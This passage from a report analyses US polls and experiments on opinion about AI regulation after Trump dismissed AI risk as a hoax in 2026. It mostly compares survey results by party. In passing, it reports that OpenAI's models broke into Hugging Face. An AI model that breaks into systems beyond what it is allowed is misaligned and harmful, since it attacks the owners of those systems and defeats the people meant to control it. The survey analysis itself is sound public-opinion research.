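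Supporters can also follow a leader who reverses his position. Trump's administration launched the programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines, but he opposed vaccination after leaving office. He also reversed his view of the Centers for Disease Control, the federal public health agency, within months. According to *Trumpism, climate and COVID*, his followers echoed both reversals. The loyalty theory predicts that Republicans who heard about the Accord would do the same.

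### How closely AI resembles these cases

| | Climate change in the United States | COVID-19 in 2020 | AI risk in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility of the harm | Gradual, and easy to confuse with ordinary weather | Illness and death within weeks | A few incidents that people read in different ways; the feared catastrophe has not happened |
| Position of the industry | The oil industry helped to spread doubt | No single industry; many businesses lost customers | Several leading AI companies affirm the risk, while Nvidia plays it down |
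| Party elites | Divided between the parties | Divided in the United States, united in Canada; in Brazil the president contradicted governors and his own health minister | Republicans divided among themselves |
| Age of the issue | Decades | Weeks | An old research topic, but new to most voters |
| Cost to the individual | Dearer energy, changes in travel and diet | Lost income and company, every day | Almost none directly |

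Visible harm limits a leader's influence only if people connect it to the risk. Gallup found that among Americans who had just had a warmer winter than usual, 68% attributed it to human-caused climate change. In the three years when solid majorities reported unusually warm winters, the share who worried a great deal about climate change rose by at least five points. Deaths from COVID-19 were easier to connect to the risk. The most visible part of AI is the data centre. In March 2026, 46% of Americans worried a great deal about data centres' effect on the environment, which was within the margin of error of the share worried about climate change (UPI, 2026). Dismissing robot takeovers does not address that worry, but the worry is also not about AI escaping human control.

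The industry's position is the clearest difference from climate change. On climate, Republicans who trusted both business and their party heard similar doubts from each. In September 2026, Trump was contradicting the heads of the AI companies he said he was protecting, which makes it harder to present the dispute as a simple contest between business and its critics.

*A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus* compared 33,142 tweets from members of Canada's federal parliament with surveys and Google searches. It found that politicians in every party treated COVID-19 as serious, and so did their supporters. Agreement among leaders may not be the only reason their supporters agreed, because Canada had fewer partisan divisions to begin with. A leader can still influence opinion when people in his own camp disagree with him, since Bolsonaro's statements had an effect even though his health minister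 was giving the opposite advice. Republican dissent on AI may therefore reduce Trump's influence without removing it.

Politicians may also divide before voters do. *Ideological polarization on anthropogenic climate change is stronger among politicians than among citizens* found a wider left-right split among politicians than among citizens in eight countries. Right-wing politicians were less likely than right-wing voters to believe in human-caused climate change. A similar split over AI could stop a law that most voters in both parties still wanted.

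Because AI policy is a new issue, a leader's dismissal of the risk could have either more or less influence on opinion. Bolsonaro spoke when few people knew how the virus spread, and behaviour began to change the next day. Voters who are new to AI policy may be just as easy to sway. But the partisan gap on climate change is so wide partly because politicians repeated their positions for decades, and in 2001 most Republicans still accepted that climate change had human causes. Six posts in a day, followed by an Accord, are not comparable to decades of repetition.

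The Brazilian numbers are especially hard to apply to AI because the personal consequences differ. Bolsonaro was giving people permission to work and see their friends, which many already wanted to do. An AI audit law would require nothing of ordinary voters, so a leader who dismisses AI risk can't offer them similar relief. On the other hand, a voter can drop support for an audit law without personal consequences, whereas a Brazilian who left home risked infection. Researchers would also have no behaviour to track with phones, since legislators would have to act first and company executives would have to comply.

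The most serious flaw in the analogy is the difference in evidence. Climate scientists have measured the warming and overwhelmingly agree on its cause, and by late March 2020 hospitals in several countries were full. Forecasts of extinction from AI have no such backing, so a voter who doubts a 10% risk is not making the same mistake as one who denies that the Earth is warming. The lack of scientific consensus also weakens the most promising remedy from the climate research. In Benegal and Scruggs's experiment, Republicans persuaded people by citing a scientific consensus. A Republican who warned about extinction from AI could not do that, and would do better to start with harms that have already occurred, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

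## Experiments and argument tests on AI regulation

No published experiment appears to have randomly told some people, and not others, where Trump, another leader or a political party stands on AI regulation. The best evidence on how leaders' positions affect opinion therefore comes from other topics. On AI, researchers have tested the kinds of argument leaders make, but without naming a leader. Pollsters have asked about policies with Trump's name attached, but without a comparison group.

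### A politician without a name

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, came closest to testing a leader cue on AI. In October and early November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. About seven in ten, chosen at random, read a statement on automation and AI by an unnamed, fictitious politician, and the rest read nothing. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to keep the country at the cutting edge of technology. In the pessimistic version, he predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. A balanced version combined the two. Those who read a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing, so they gave it far more attention than most people give a politician's post.

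Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and whether they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org. Among people who had read no statement, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign. The table shows how each statement changed those figures, in percentage points.

| Statement | Politicians should intervene | Would sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
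| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

The optimistic politician in the experiment most closely resembles Trump in September 2026, and he lowered demand for intervention only to about 61%, while the pessimistic one raised it to about 71%. Most people wanted intervention to begin with, so the optimist had more people to persuade than the pessimist did, and a shortage of them cannot explain his weaker effect. The comparison with Trump is limited, however, because the optimist only praised AI and did not accuse anyone of a hoax.

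Participants also chose from a list of nine policies, including stronger regulation of AI and social media and breaking up big technology companies. People who had read any of the statements, even the optimistic one, were slightly more likely to choose these limits on technology companies, although the evidence is borderline. Greater salience could explain this, since even praise makes people think about AI.

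The optimist may have reduced activism more clearly than he changed opinion, since willingness to sign fell mostly for the pessimistic petition. However, this result measures only what people said they would do. Only about 3% of participants went on to sign anything, and the researchers could not link those signatures to the statements.

The optimist's effect on demand for intervention came entirely from people who had been pessimistic about AI and jobs beforehand. People were open to an argument against their own view, as in Tappin, Berinsky and Rand's experiments on party leaders. Participants' political ideology made no significant difference. The speaker had no party label, so neither the left nor the right had a reason for distrust. Trump's name would have given many participants such a reason.

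Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later and found no remaining difference in policy views between the groups. Trump's election and the fall of the German government happened in between and may have masked a small effect. The statements were also about jobs, whereas Trump was denying that AI could destroy humanity, and voters may react differently to the two subjects.

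### Surveys that name Trump

In May 2026, when Trump was still considering federal tests of AI models, Morning Consult polled 750 Republican voters about the idea on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. The question in ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) began with the statement that White House officials had announced Trump's interest in a plan to test advanced AI systems for national security risks before their public release. Of these voters, 77% supported the plan (47% strongly and 30% somewhat), 13% opposed it, and 11% were not sure.

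Everyone in the Morning Consult survey heard Trump's name, so the results can't show whether his support makes Republicans more likely to support AI safety regulation. Morning Consult could have tested this by describing the same plan without his name to a random half of the sample. With about 375 people in each half, it could have detected a difference in support of roughly 6 points or more.

Other surveys offer only a rough comparison. In the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a University of Maryland survey, 84% of Republicans favoured mandatory tests for AI that makes important decisions about people, in a question that did not mention Trump. That survey gave respondents almost no way to answer "not sure", and leaving unsure respondents out of the ARI survey raises support there to 86%. But in a June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, another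 advocacy group, only 64% of Republicans supported a "formal review process" for the most advanced models, according to the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* The proposals were worded too differently to tell whether Trump's name raised support by 13 points, had no effect, or lowered it by a few points.

The ARI survey gives some reason to doubt that support depended on Trump's name. In questions that did not mention him, 85% supported independent audits and 71% supported a legal requirement for independent security testing. But these questions came after two that had described Trump as open to safeguards, which may have influenced the answers. The sponsor also had an interest in finding high support, and "national security" is a justification that appeals to Republicans.

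In another question in the survey, respondents chose between quotes from two members of Trump's own circle. David Sacks, by then his former AI adviser, said, "We've got to let the private sector cook", while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We're going to make sure that things stay safe." Respondents sided with Bessent by 71% to 12%. Both men had served Trump, so Republicans could not choose simply by siding with the president. But the options differed in both speaker and wording, so the result does not isolate the effect of either, and Bessent's promise of safety is hard to object to.

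The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* also does not separate the effect of the messenger from that of the message. Voters agreed more strongly with statements by Pope Leo XIV and Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican critic of AI companies, than with one by the AI investor Marc Andreessen. To separate the two effects, the institute would have had to attribute Hawley's words to Andreessen for some respondents and Andreessen's to Hawley for others.

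Pollsters have also mentioned Trump in questions to his opponents. Demand Progress (2025), a progressive advocacy group, told 747 Democrats that a bill to stop states from regulating AI came mainly from Trump and some Republicans. By 71% to 14%, they wanted Democratic leaders in Congress to oppose it. Backlash against Trump may explain this result, but many Democrats would have disliked such a bill whoever proposed it, and the poll again had no version without his name for comparison.

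### Competition with China

In an experiment reported in January 2019, before ChatGPT's release, researchers tested an earlier form of the race frame by randomly assigning Americans to read one of three short news articles or none. One article quoted a national security official who wanted heavy investment to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk on the danger that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, and the third quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. Participants then said whether they wanted more military investment in AI and cooperation with China, including common safety standards.

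*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, reports that the article in favour of the race had little effect. Only the Musk article had a clear effect, cutting agreement with more military investment by 27%. The experiment measured only the effect of further exposure to the race frame, because all participants, including those who read no article, had first been told that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. The result is therefore weak evidence that the frame itself has little influence. The questions also covered weapons and cooperation, not domestic rules for companies.

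Two more recent experiments, with 39 and 40 participants, are too small to be conclusive. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Mikko reports asking some participants to imagine being US president after a Chinese AI breakthrough and to decide whether to order a military strike. Nine in ten conservatives ordered it, compared with two in ten liberals, but the scenario did not significantly change support for international cooperation. With about 20 people in each group, a difference in support of less than 30 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

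*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a conjoint experiment, in which people judge policy proposals whose features vary at random. One proposal might aim at people's safety through international rules, and another at innovation through national ones. Across thousands of combinations, researchers can estimate how much each feature raises or lowers support. In seven countries, people preferred proposals that put safety ahead of innovation. Ideology did not shape support for AI regulation, although the researchers had expected people on the left to favour government regulation more than people on the right. The race argument appeals to fear of a particular rival as well as to innovation.

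In the University of Maryland survey, 1,202 adults read a briefing on AI, then five arguments for and five against mandatory tests before release. Experts from both sides had reviewed the text. Respondents rated how convincing each argument was before giving their own view. The survey ran from 30 July to 7 August 2025, about a week after the White House published its Action Plan.

Every argument against testing convinced a majority of respondents. The claim that caution would hurt innovation convinced 60% of all respondents and 65% of Republicans. The most convincing argument, that federal bureaucrats would put their own political bias into the tests, convinced 69% of all respondents and 73% of Republicans. The arguments for testing each convinced between 77% and 84% of respondents, and 79% favoured testing in the end.

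Many people, then, found an argument convincing but still voted against it. Since 73% of Republicans accepted the point about bureaucrats and 84% favoured testing, at least 57% must have done both. Most of a leader's supporters can thus find a dismissal of AI regulation reasonable without changing their position. Pollsters who ask only whether people agree with an argument will therefore overstate its influence.

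None of the five arguments against testing mentioned China. The closest to the race frame was an argument later in the survey against a treaty to ban weapons that can fire without a human decision. Respondents read that such weapons would spare civilians, that countries that refused to sign or cheated would gain an advantage, and that "We should not tie our arm behind our back." The argument convinced 60%, but 74% still supported a treaty, including 75% of Republicans. In the programme's announcement, *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the comparable figure for 2024 is 81%. Support for pre-release tests barely changed over the same period, from 81% to 79%.

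Respondents gave their opinions only after reading the arguments, and no comparison group answered without reading them. The 79% therefore measures opinion after a balanced debate and cannot show which arguments changed it. Everyone also read that some experts considered fears of uncontrollable AI "exaggerated and an overreaction", a mild version of Trump's later claim. Support for testing was still high, but the question was about testing programs that decide on matters such as loans and medical coverage.

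*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports on a Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. A majority preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead over China as a result. Republicans were less supportive than others, but more of them chose stricter rules than opposed them. In response to a similar question in March 2025, majorities in every party group supported stricter rules even if these made American companies less competitive.

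This is a forced choice, not an experiment, because everyone answers the same question. It measures which of two goals people rank higher, but not how much mentioning China changed their answers. Suppose 58% choose strict rules when the question mentions China. If 60% would have chosen them without that mention, the race argument has almost no effect. If 78% would have, the argument has moved a fifth of all voters away from strict rules, which makes it very effective even though most people still reject it. Change Research could have distinguished these cases by leaving China out of the question for half of its sample.

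A forced choice also makes people accept a conflict that they may not believe in. Trump's opponents could answer that America can require audits without losing its lead, and his supporters could answer that falling behind would itself be dangerous, but the question doesn't allow either answer. Other pollsters have found the same preference. TIME reported in 2024 that three-quarters of each party's voters preferred a careful approach over racing China, in a poll by the AI Policy Institute. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a poll conducted for a coalition of artists and writers whose work AI threatens. Both sponsors wanted regulation, so they had reason to choose wording that favored it.

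Most Americans think it matters that the US leads in AI. In spring 2025, the research organisation RAND asked 2,000 adults to rate the importance of US leadership in AI from 0 to 10. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (RAND, 2025) reports that 72% chose 6 or higher, and that the same share rated their concern about China taking the lead at 6 or higher. A June 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026) found less enthusiasm, with 43% calling US leadership extremely or very important, but Pew offered worded answers instead of a numerical scale.

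*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that 78% of respondents to the RAND survey rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI systems at 6 or higher. Given the share who rated US leadership highly, at least half of all respondents must have given high ratings to both. When Trump says that America has to win, he is repeating something these people already believe, and they have not taken it as a reason to give up oversight.

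People who fear China may also prefer a treaty to no rules. In message tests by Engagious (2026), some conservative men worried that American regulation would leave China unrestricted, but most of those men supported a binding international agreement. In the ARI survey, 77% of Republicans supported Trump making China "agree to American rules" on AI. Yet when Fox News (2026) asked voters a week later whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act independently, about six in ten Republicans chose independence. Trump's name and the questions' wording may each explain some of the contrast. Making China accept American rules is different from coordinating with other countries, and ARI's question did not make people choose between two policies.

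### How the risk is described

Trump aimed most of his ridicule at the idea of AI taking over the world. Some critics of AI companies have long disliked that idea too, but because they fear that talk of extinction distracts from harms such as biased algorithms and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 participants. They randomly showed participants news headlines about catastrophic risk, AI's immediate effects on society or its benefits.

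In one experiment, headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them much more in every case. If concern about one danger does not reduce concern about the other, a president might persuade people that AI will never take over and still leave them with most of their worries. That is an inference from an experiment on warnings, and nobody has shown that a dismissal would lower concern about catastrophe without changing concern about present harms. A voter who stops believing warnings about extinction might also start to doubt other warnings from the same people.

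Warnings of extinction may also be a poor way to get people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, covering six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. On each of 15 screens, people saw four messages and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. In the scores calculated from these choices, jobs came first and children also did well. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups.

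This method, known as maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating every message highly, but it only ranks the messages against each other. Because there was no control group that saw no messages, the results don't show which messages, if any, increase support for regulation. People are also poor judges of what will move them to act. In the researchers' focus groups, participants cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and thought it was up to them to retrain.

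Because each theme had only three messages, one clumsy sentence can also distort a theme's average, as one about an AI therapist did for mental health. The researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public on AI, though their result does not especially favour the movement's best-known warning. They ran the test in October 2025, eleven months before the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, and a message about extinction may be less abstract to people who have since read his account of it.

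If the ranking still holds, Trump attacked the fear that was least likely to prompt voters to contact their representatives. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. A Republican senator who wants testing could therefore talk about terrorists and biological weapons, as the White House did in the Action Plan, without defending the claim that AI will kill everyone.

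In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) measured belief in a harm and support for regulating it in the same experiment. Some of their 2,142 American participants read that AI saves energy, others read that it uses as much energy as whole countries, and a control group read neither. The researchers attributed each text to a scientist for some readers and to a journalist for others. All participants then answered questions on scales from −100 to 100.

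The negative text lowered people's rating of AI's environmental impact by 29 points, but raised their support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5. The positive text raised the rating by 21 points and lowered support for regulation by 4, though the change in support was not quite statistically significant. Beliefs about the harm changed at least four times as much as support for regulation. If AI risk works the same way, a leader could persuade many supporters that the danger is a hoax but reduce their support for audits only slightly. However, environmental harm is a matter of degree, and denying a danger outright, as Trump did, could have a larger effect.

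Brodeur and colleagues also found that the negative text made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, while the positive text did not make them more optimistic. Together with the result for unnamed politicians in the earlier experiment, this suggests that reassurance about AI changes opinion less easily than alarm does. But the positive text was mostly about heating and other building systems, while the negative one was about AI as a whole, so the difference in topic may explain part of the result.

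It made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message. This suggests that a scientist's name alone would not make the case for regulation much stronger. The result doesn't show what effect a president could have, because neither messenger belonged to a party.

### Political divisions over AI's effects

Leaders may find it easier to divide voters over AI if voters have already begun to disagree about it. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in *Public Opinion Quarterly* that found deep disagreement about AI's economic effects. The disagreement tended to follow existing political lines in North America.

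That warning is in tension with the finding by Battiston and colleagues that political statements about AI made people's petition choices more moderate, whatever their ideology. Both can be true, however. People on the left and right may expect different things from AI and still respond alike to a politician who belongs to neither side. A partisan leader could turn their different expectations into a dispute between parties, which an experiment with an unnamed speaker would not detect. People may also disagree about jobs while agreeing on safety tests, as Democrats and Republicans did in the University of Maryland survey.

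Personal experience with AI could affect opinion on regulation independently of what politicians say. Battiston and colleagues cite an experiment by Anelli and colleagues (2025) in which workers watched videos of a language model doing the main task of their own occupation. The videos changed their support for AI regulation and for a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. Workers who have seen AI do their work may therefore be harder to convince that fear of it is a hoax.

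*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang 2026), a trial registered by an economist at Villanova University, might help explain when such fears become political. Participants first say what they expect from AI. A random third then reflect on the economic group they belong to, another third on their cultural group, and the rest on neither. All then divide $100 among four organisations that deal with different consequences of AI, and give their views on policies about inequality, retraining, national security and discrimination. If reflecting on their cultural group changes participants' answers and reflecting on their economic group does not, a leader who presents AI as part of a cultural conflict may have more influence than one who talks about wages.

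Wang's trial was planned to end on 1 November 2026, and the registry lists no results. It does not show participants a leader's position or ask about testing or audits. With 600 to 800 participants, it could reliably detect an effect only if it was large enough to move an average person to about the 60th percentile of the comparison group. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (2026), a trial registered in June, includes an index of support for AI regulation, but it has no published results either. Its participants answered between 16 and 27 June, before Trump called AI risk a hoax. Wang's trial began on 19 August, and Trump's posts appeared partway through its planned run, so people who took part in October may have started with different opinions from those who took part in August.

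## What opinion polls show before and after the dismissals

In polls taken later in September 2026, after Trump's posts of the 14th, Republicans were less worried about AI than Democrats. But the parties' views had begun to diverge well before the posts, and pollsters rarely asked the same question in the same words before and after them.

### Opinion before the posts

For several years, Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, describe Pew surveys that asked whether the growing use of AI made people more concerned than excited. The share of Democrats who were more concerned rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in June 2025. The Republican share fell 9 points after 2023, to 50%. Most of the Democratic rise came while Joe Biden was president and so cannot have been a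 backlash against Trump's AI policy.

Republicans and Democrats still had similar views of AI's risks in October 2025. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,519 adults that month, in which 47% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats rated AI as very or extremely risky for society.

Questions about the government divided people more. In 2024, under Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, under Trump, the figures were 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). The most likely reason is that people trust a regulator more when their own party runs it, as Democrats did in the experiment on spraying citrus trees. However, the share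 who doubted that companies would use AI responsibly also fell among Republicans, from 60% to 53%, and rose among Democrats, from 59% to 65%. The companies had not changed hands, so the new president's control of the agencies cannot explain the whole shift.

People can doubt that the government will regulate AI well and still want it to try. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,330 adults conducted between 17 February and 20 March. In the survey, 77% of Democrats, 72% of independents and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Even among people who expected AI to have a very positive impact on the country, 43% said the same.

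Annenberg also asked whether Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent in 2024, would have handled eight issues better than he had. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points.

By the summer, Democrats and Republicans were starting to diverge over the speed of AI. At the end of May, 71% of Democrats, 59% of independents and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to YouGov's *Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more*. In late July, YouGov found that 68% of Democrats, 65% of independents and 56% of Republicans thought so. The Republican figure fell 10 points in eight weeks, even though the July poll came only days after OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

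Disapproval of Trump's handling of AI was also growing before he published the posts. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) was published on 14 September and based on interviews completed earlier. Of 1,000 respondents, 57% said he had handled AI poorly, 7 points more than in March, and 23% said he had handled it well. A pollster who first asked about this in late September could easily have attributed the disapproval to the posts, although it had been growing for six months.

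### The polls that followed

The earliest poll after the posts was *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September. Its sponsor was probably the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation. The results file names no sponsor, but its layout matches a June file from the institute (AI Policy Institute, 2026), and the institute's *New Polling* (2026) describes the institute's sampling in almost the same words. Asked whether they put safety or innovation first in AI, 76% of respondents chose safety and 12% chose innovation. Few people like to rank anything above safety, so the result is weak evidence of how many would accept a particular rule that slowed innovation.

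Trump returned to the subject in a post on Saturday 19 September, listing the "destruction" of AI among the hoaxes he attributed to Democrats, according to *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails* (Stan, 2026). Two more polls were under way at the time, so some people in each answered before the post and others after it. The Economist/YouGov (2026) polled from 18 to 21 September, with a sample that included 1,401 registered voters, and Reuters/Ipsos polled from 17 to 20 September. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing. Respondents also thought, by 73% to 23%, that it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of the rest of the world, Lange reports.

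AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) puts the share who hold that view at 64%. About eight in ten adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and the shares were similar in both parties. Republicans gave more weight than Democrats to economic growth and to competing with countries such as China, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). But slightly less than half of all adults rated competition with China as extremely or very important, even though the president and his officials had been stressing it since early 2025.

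Reuters/Ipsos asked registered voters more questions in a six-day poll that began just after Trump and the companies signed the Accord and ended on 5 October. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) quotes the poll's main finding, that most voters wanted new regulations. 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese account of the results, gives figures by party.

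The table sets the party figures from these polls side by side.

| What respondents said | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety comes before innovation | *Trump and AI*, 15–16 September | 80% | 73% | 7 points |
| The government should regulate AI more strictly | Reuters/Ipsos, 30 September–5 October | 80% | 61% | 19 points |
| AI is developing too quickly | AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
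| The risks of AI are very serious | Economist/YouGov, 18–21 September | 53% | 29% | 24 points |
| Disapprove of Trump's handling of AI policy | *Trump and AI*, 15–16 September | 86% | 18% | 68 points |

The figures on serious risks come from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

The partisan gap in views of the president was nearly three times as wide as the gap on any question about AI itself. A poll on his handling of AI mostly measures what people think of him, so it is a poor substitute for a poll on regulation.

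If the samples are comparable, at least 32% of Republicans wanted stricter regulation without regarding the risks as very serious. Some of them may have thought the risks somewhat serious, and others may have been thinking of their jobs. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters called AI a threat to American workers, compared with 60% who said the same of illegal immigration. In addition, 62% worried that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future, three weeks after Trump had denied that it could.

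Republicans who wanted stricter regulation were not always dissatisfied with Trump, either. In the October poll, a third of Republicans said his administration was not taking AI risks seriously enough, but 61% wanted stricter regulation, so at least 28% wanted stricter rules without faulting the administration. They may have given Trump credit for the Accord, or they may not have thought making rules was his job. Either way, a Republican senator could vote for an audit law without most of these voters seeing it as an attack on the president.

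Opposition to data centres is separate from fear of AI, although Trump grouped them together. In a New York Times/Siena poll of 1,503 likely voters that Stan cites, 47% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats opposed building data centres. When UMass Poll asked people to explain their views in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment or natural resources, and only 13% mentioned a general distrust of AI and its industry. A rise in opposition to data centres would therefore be weak evidence that Trump's dismissal of AI risk had failed.

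### Republicans who were not sure

On 15 and 16 September, 77% of Republican likely voters approved of Trump's performance as president, 23% disapproved and almost none were unsure. On his AI policy, 40% approved, 18% disapproved and 42% were not sure. His approval was 37 points lower on AI, but disapproval was also 5 points lower. Republicans who liked Trump but disliked his AI policy, or did not know what it was, withheld judgement instead of criticising him.

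AI policy is new and few people follow it, but lack of information alone does not seem to explain why so many Republicans were not sure. Only 10% of Democrats were not sure, and there is no reason to think they knew so much more about the subject. A Democrat who knew nothing about Trump's AI policy could still answer from a general opinion of him, and most seem to have done so, since 95% disapproved of his performance and 86% of his AI policy. Republicans could have done the same, but of the 77% who approved of him overall, at least 37 percentage points did not approve of his AI policy.

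Some of those who chose "not sure" probably liked Trump but suspected that he disagreed with them about AI, and that answer could let them avoid the conflict. At least half of all Republicans in the survey both approved of his performance and put safety before innovation (77 + 73 − 100 = 50). Only 28% of Republicans thought safety was his priority, while 42% thought innovation was.

If these voters were uninformed, they should have moved towards Trump as his message reached them, unless other Republicans contradicted him. If they disagreed with him and did not want to admit it, hearing him again would have made little difference. A pollster could distinguish the two explanations by first asking respondents what Trump's position was. Those who knew it and still answered "not sure" would be the ones who did not want to admit they disagreed.

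Later polls do not track this group, but they suggest how much the number of unsure people depends on the pollster. The last column below excludes people who gave no clear view, to make the polls easier to compare.

| Trump's handling of AI | Approve or "well" | Disapprove or "poorly" | No clear view | Approval among people with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMass Poll, published 14 September | 23% | 57% | 20% | 29% |
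| *Trump and AI*, 15–16 September | 19% | 52% | 29% | 27% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 31% | 67% | 2% | 32% |
| Navigator Research, 1–5 October | 33% | 52% | 15% | 39% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, early November | 26% | 56% | 18% | 32% |

The Navigator figures are from Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), and the November figures are from EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence*. Approval of Trump's handling of AI was 12 points higher at the end of September than in the middle of the month, but disapproval was also 15 points higher, because AP-NORC's poll left hardly anyone without an opinion. When AP-NORC (2026) asks about the president's overall performance, it follows up with people who do not answer by asking which way they lean. A similar follow-up on AI would explain why so few people had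 no opinion. Among people with an opinion, approval ranges from 27% to 39% across the polls, with no steady trend. The polls also sampled different groups, some surveying adults and others likely or registered voters.

Voters were just as uncertain about the parties. In July, 51% of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. AP-NORC found that 23% trusted the Democratic Party more on AI, 21% trusted the Republican Party more and 39% trusted neither. In a Fox News poll in April, Democrats led 51% to 46%, which left only about 3% who did not choose a party. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a small Republican lead in the New York Times/Siena poll. These results conflict less than they seem to, because many people have no preference and will pick a party only if the question makes them.

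Public uncertainty about AI leaves leaders room to shape opinion, as it tends to on new issues. Navigator found that 44% of respondents were unsure which party they trusted on AI or trusted neither, compared with 20% on immigration. A statement from Trump could still decide what some Republicans think, and so could one from a Republican who supports regulation.

### Comparing the changes

A comparison of changes, the Republican change minus the Democratic one, requires four figures from one question in identical words.

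Small differences in question wording can make before-and-after comparisons unreliable. In a YouGov (2026) poll of 9 to 11 May, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans said AI development was moving too fast. Three weeks later, when the question was whether AI was advancing too quickly, the figures were 71% and 66%. The partisan gap shrank from 9 points to 5, but it is impossible to tell how much of that change came from the new wording.

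Pew's question about confidence in government has all four figures. For the share of each party with little or no confidence, the calculation gives (61 − 70) − (74 − 54) = −9 − 20 = −29 points. This large partisan shift was complete seven months before Trump called AI risk a hoax. The YouGov question about AI advancing too quickly gives (56 − 66) − (68 − 71) = −7 points between the end of May and late July. Neither period includes the September posts, yet the same method produces changes that an analyst might have attributed to them.

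Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, has the best repeated question with results for Republicans from before and after 14 September. The project asks whether people have a favourable view of AI and subtracts the unfavourable share from the favourable share. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) presents the September results from a file dated 14 September, so respondents had probably answered before the posts. Navigator asked again from 1 to 5 October.

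Navigator's October report gives no figure for Democrats, but the change among non-Republicans can be estimated. If Republicans made up 40% of each sample, the overall result is 0.4 times the Republican figure plus 0.6 times the non-Republican figure.

| Net favourability of AI | December 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | +17 | −1 | +15 |
| Whole sample | +8 | −9 | +1 |
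| Everyone except Republicans (estimate) | +2 | −14 | −8 |

Between September and October, Republicans became 16 points more favourable to AI and everyone else about 6 points more favourable, a difference of about 10 points. A larger shift among Republicans is what one would expect if Trump had persuaded some of them. The difference would still be between 9 and 11 points if Republicans made up 35% or 45% of the sample.

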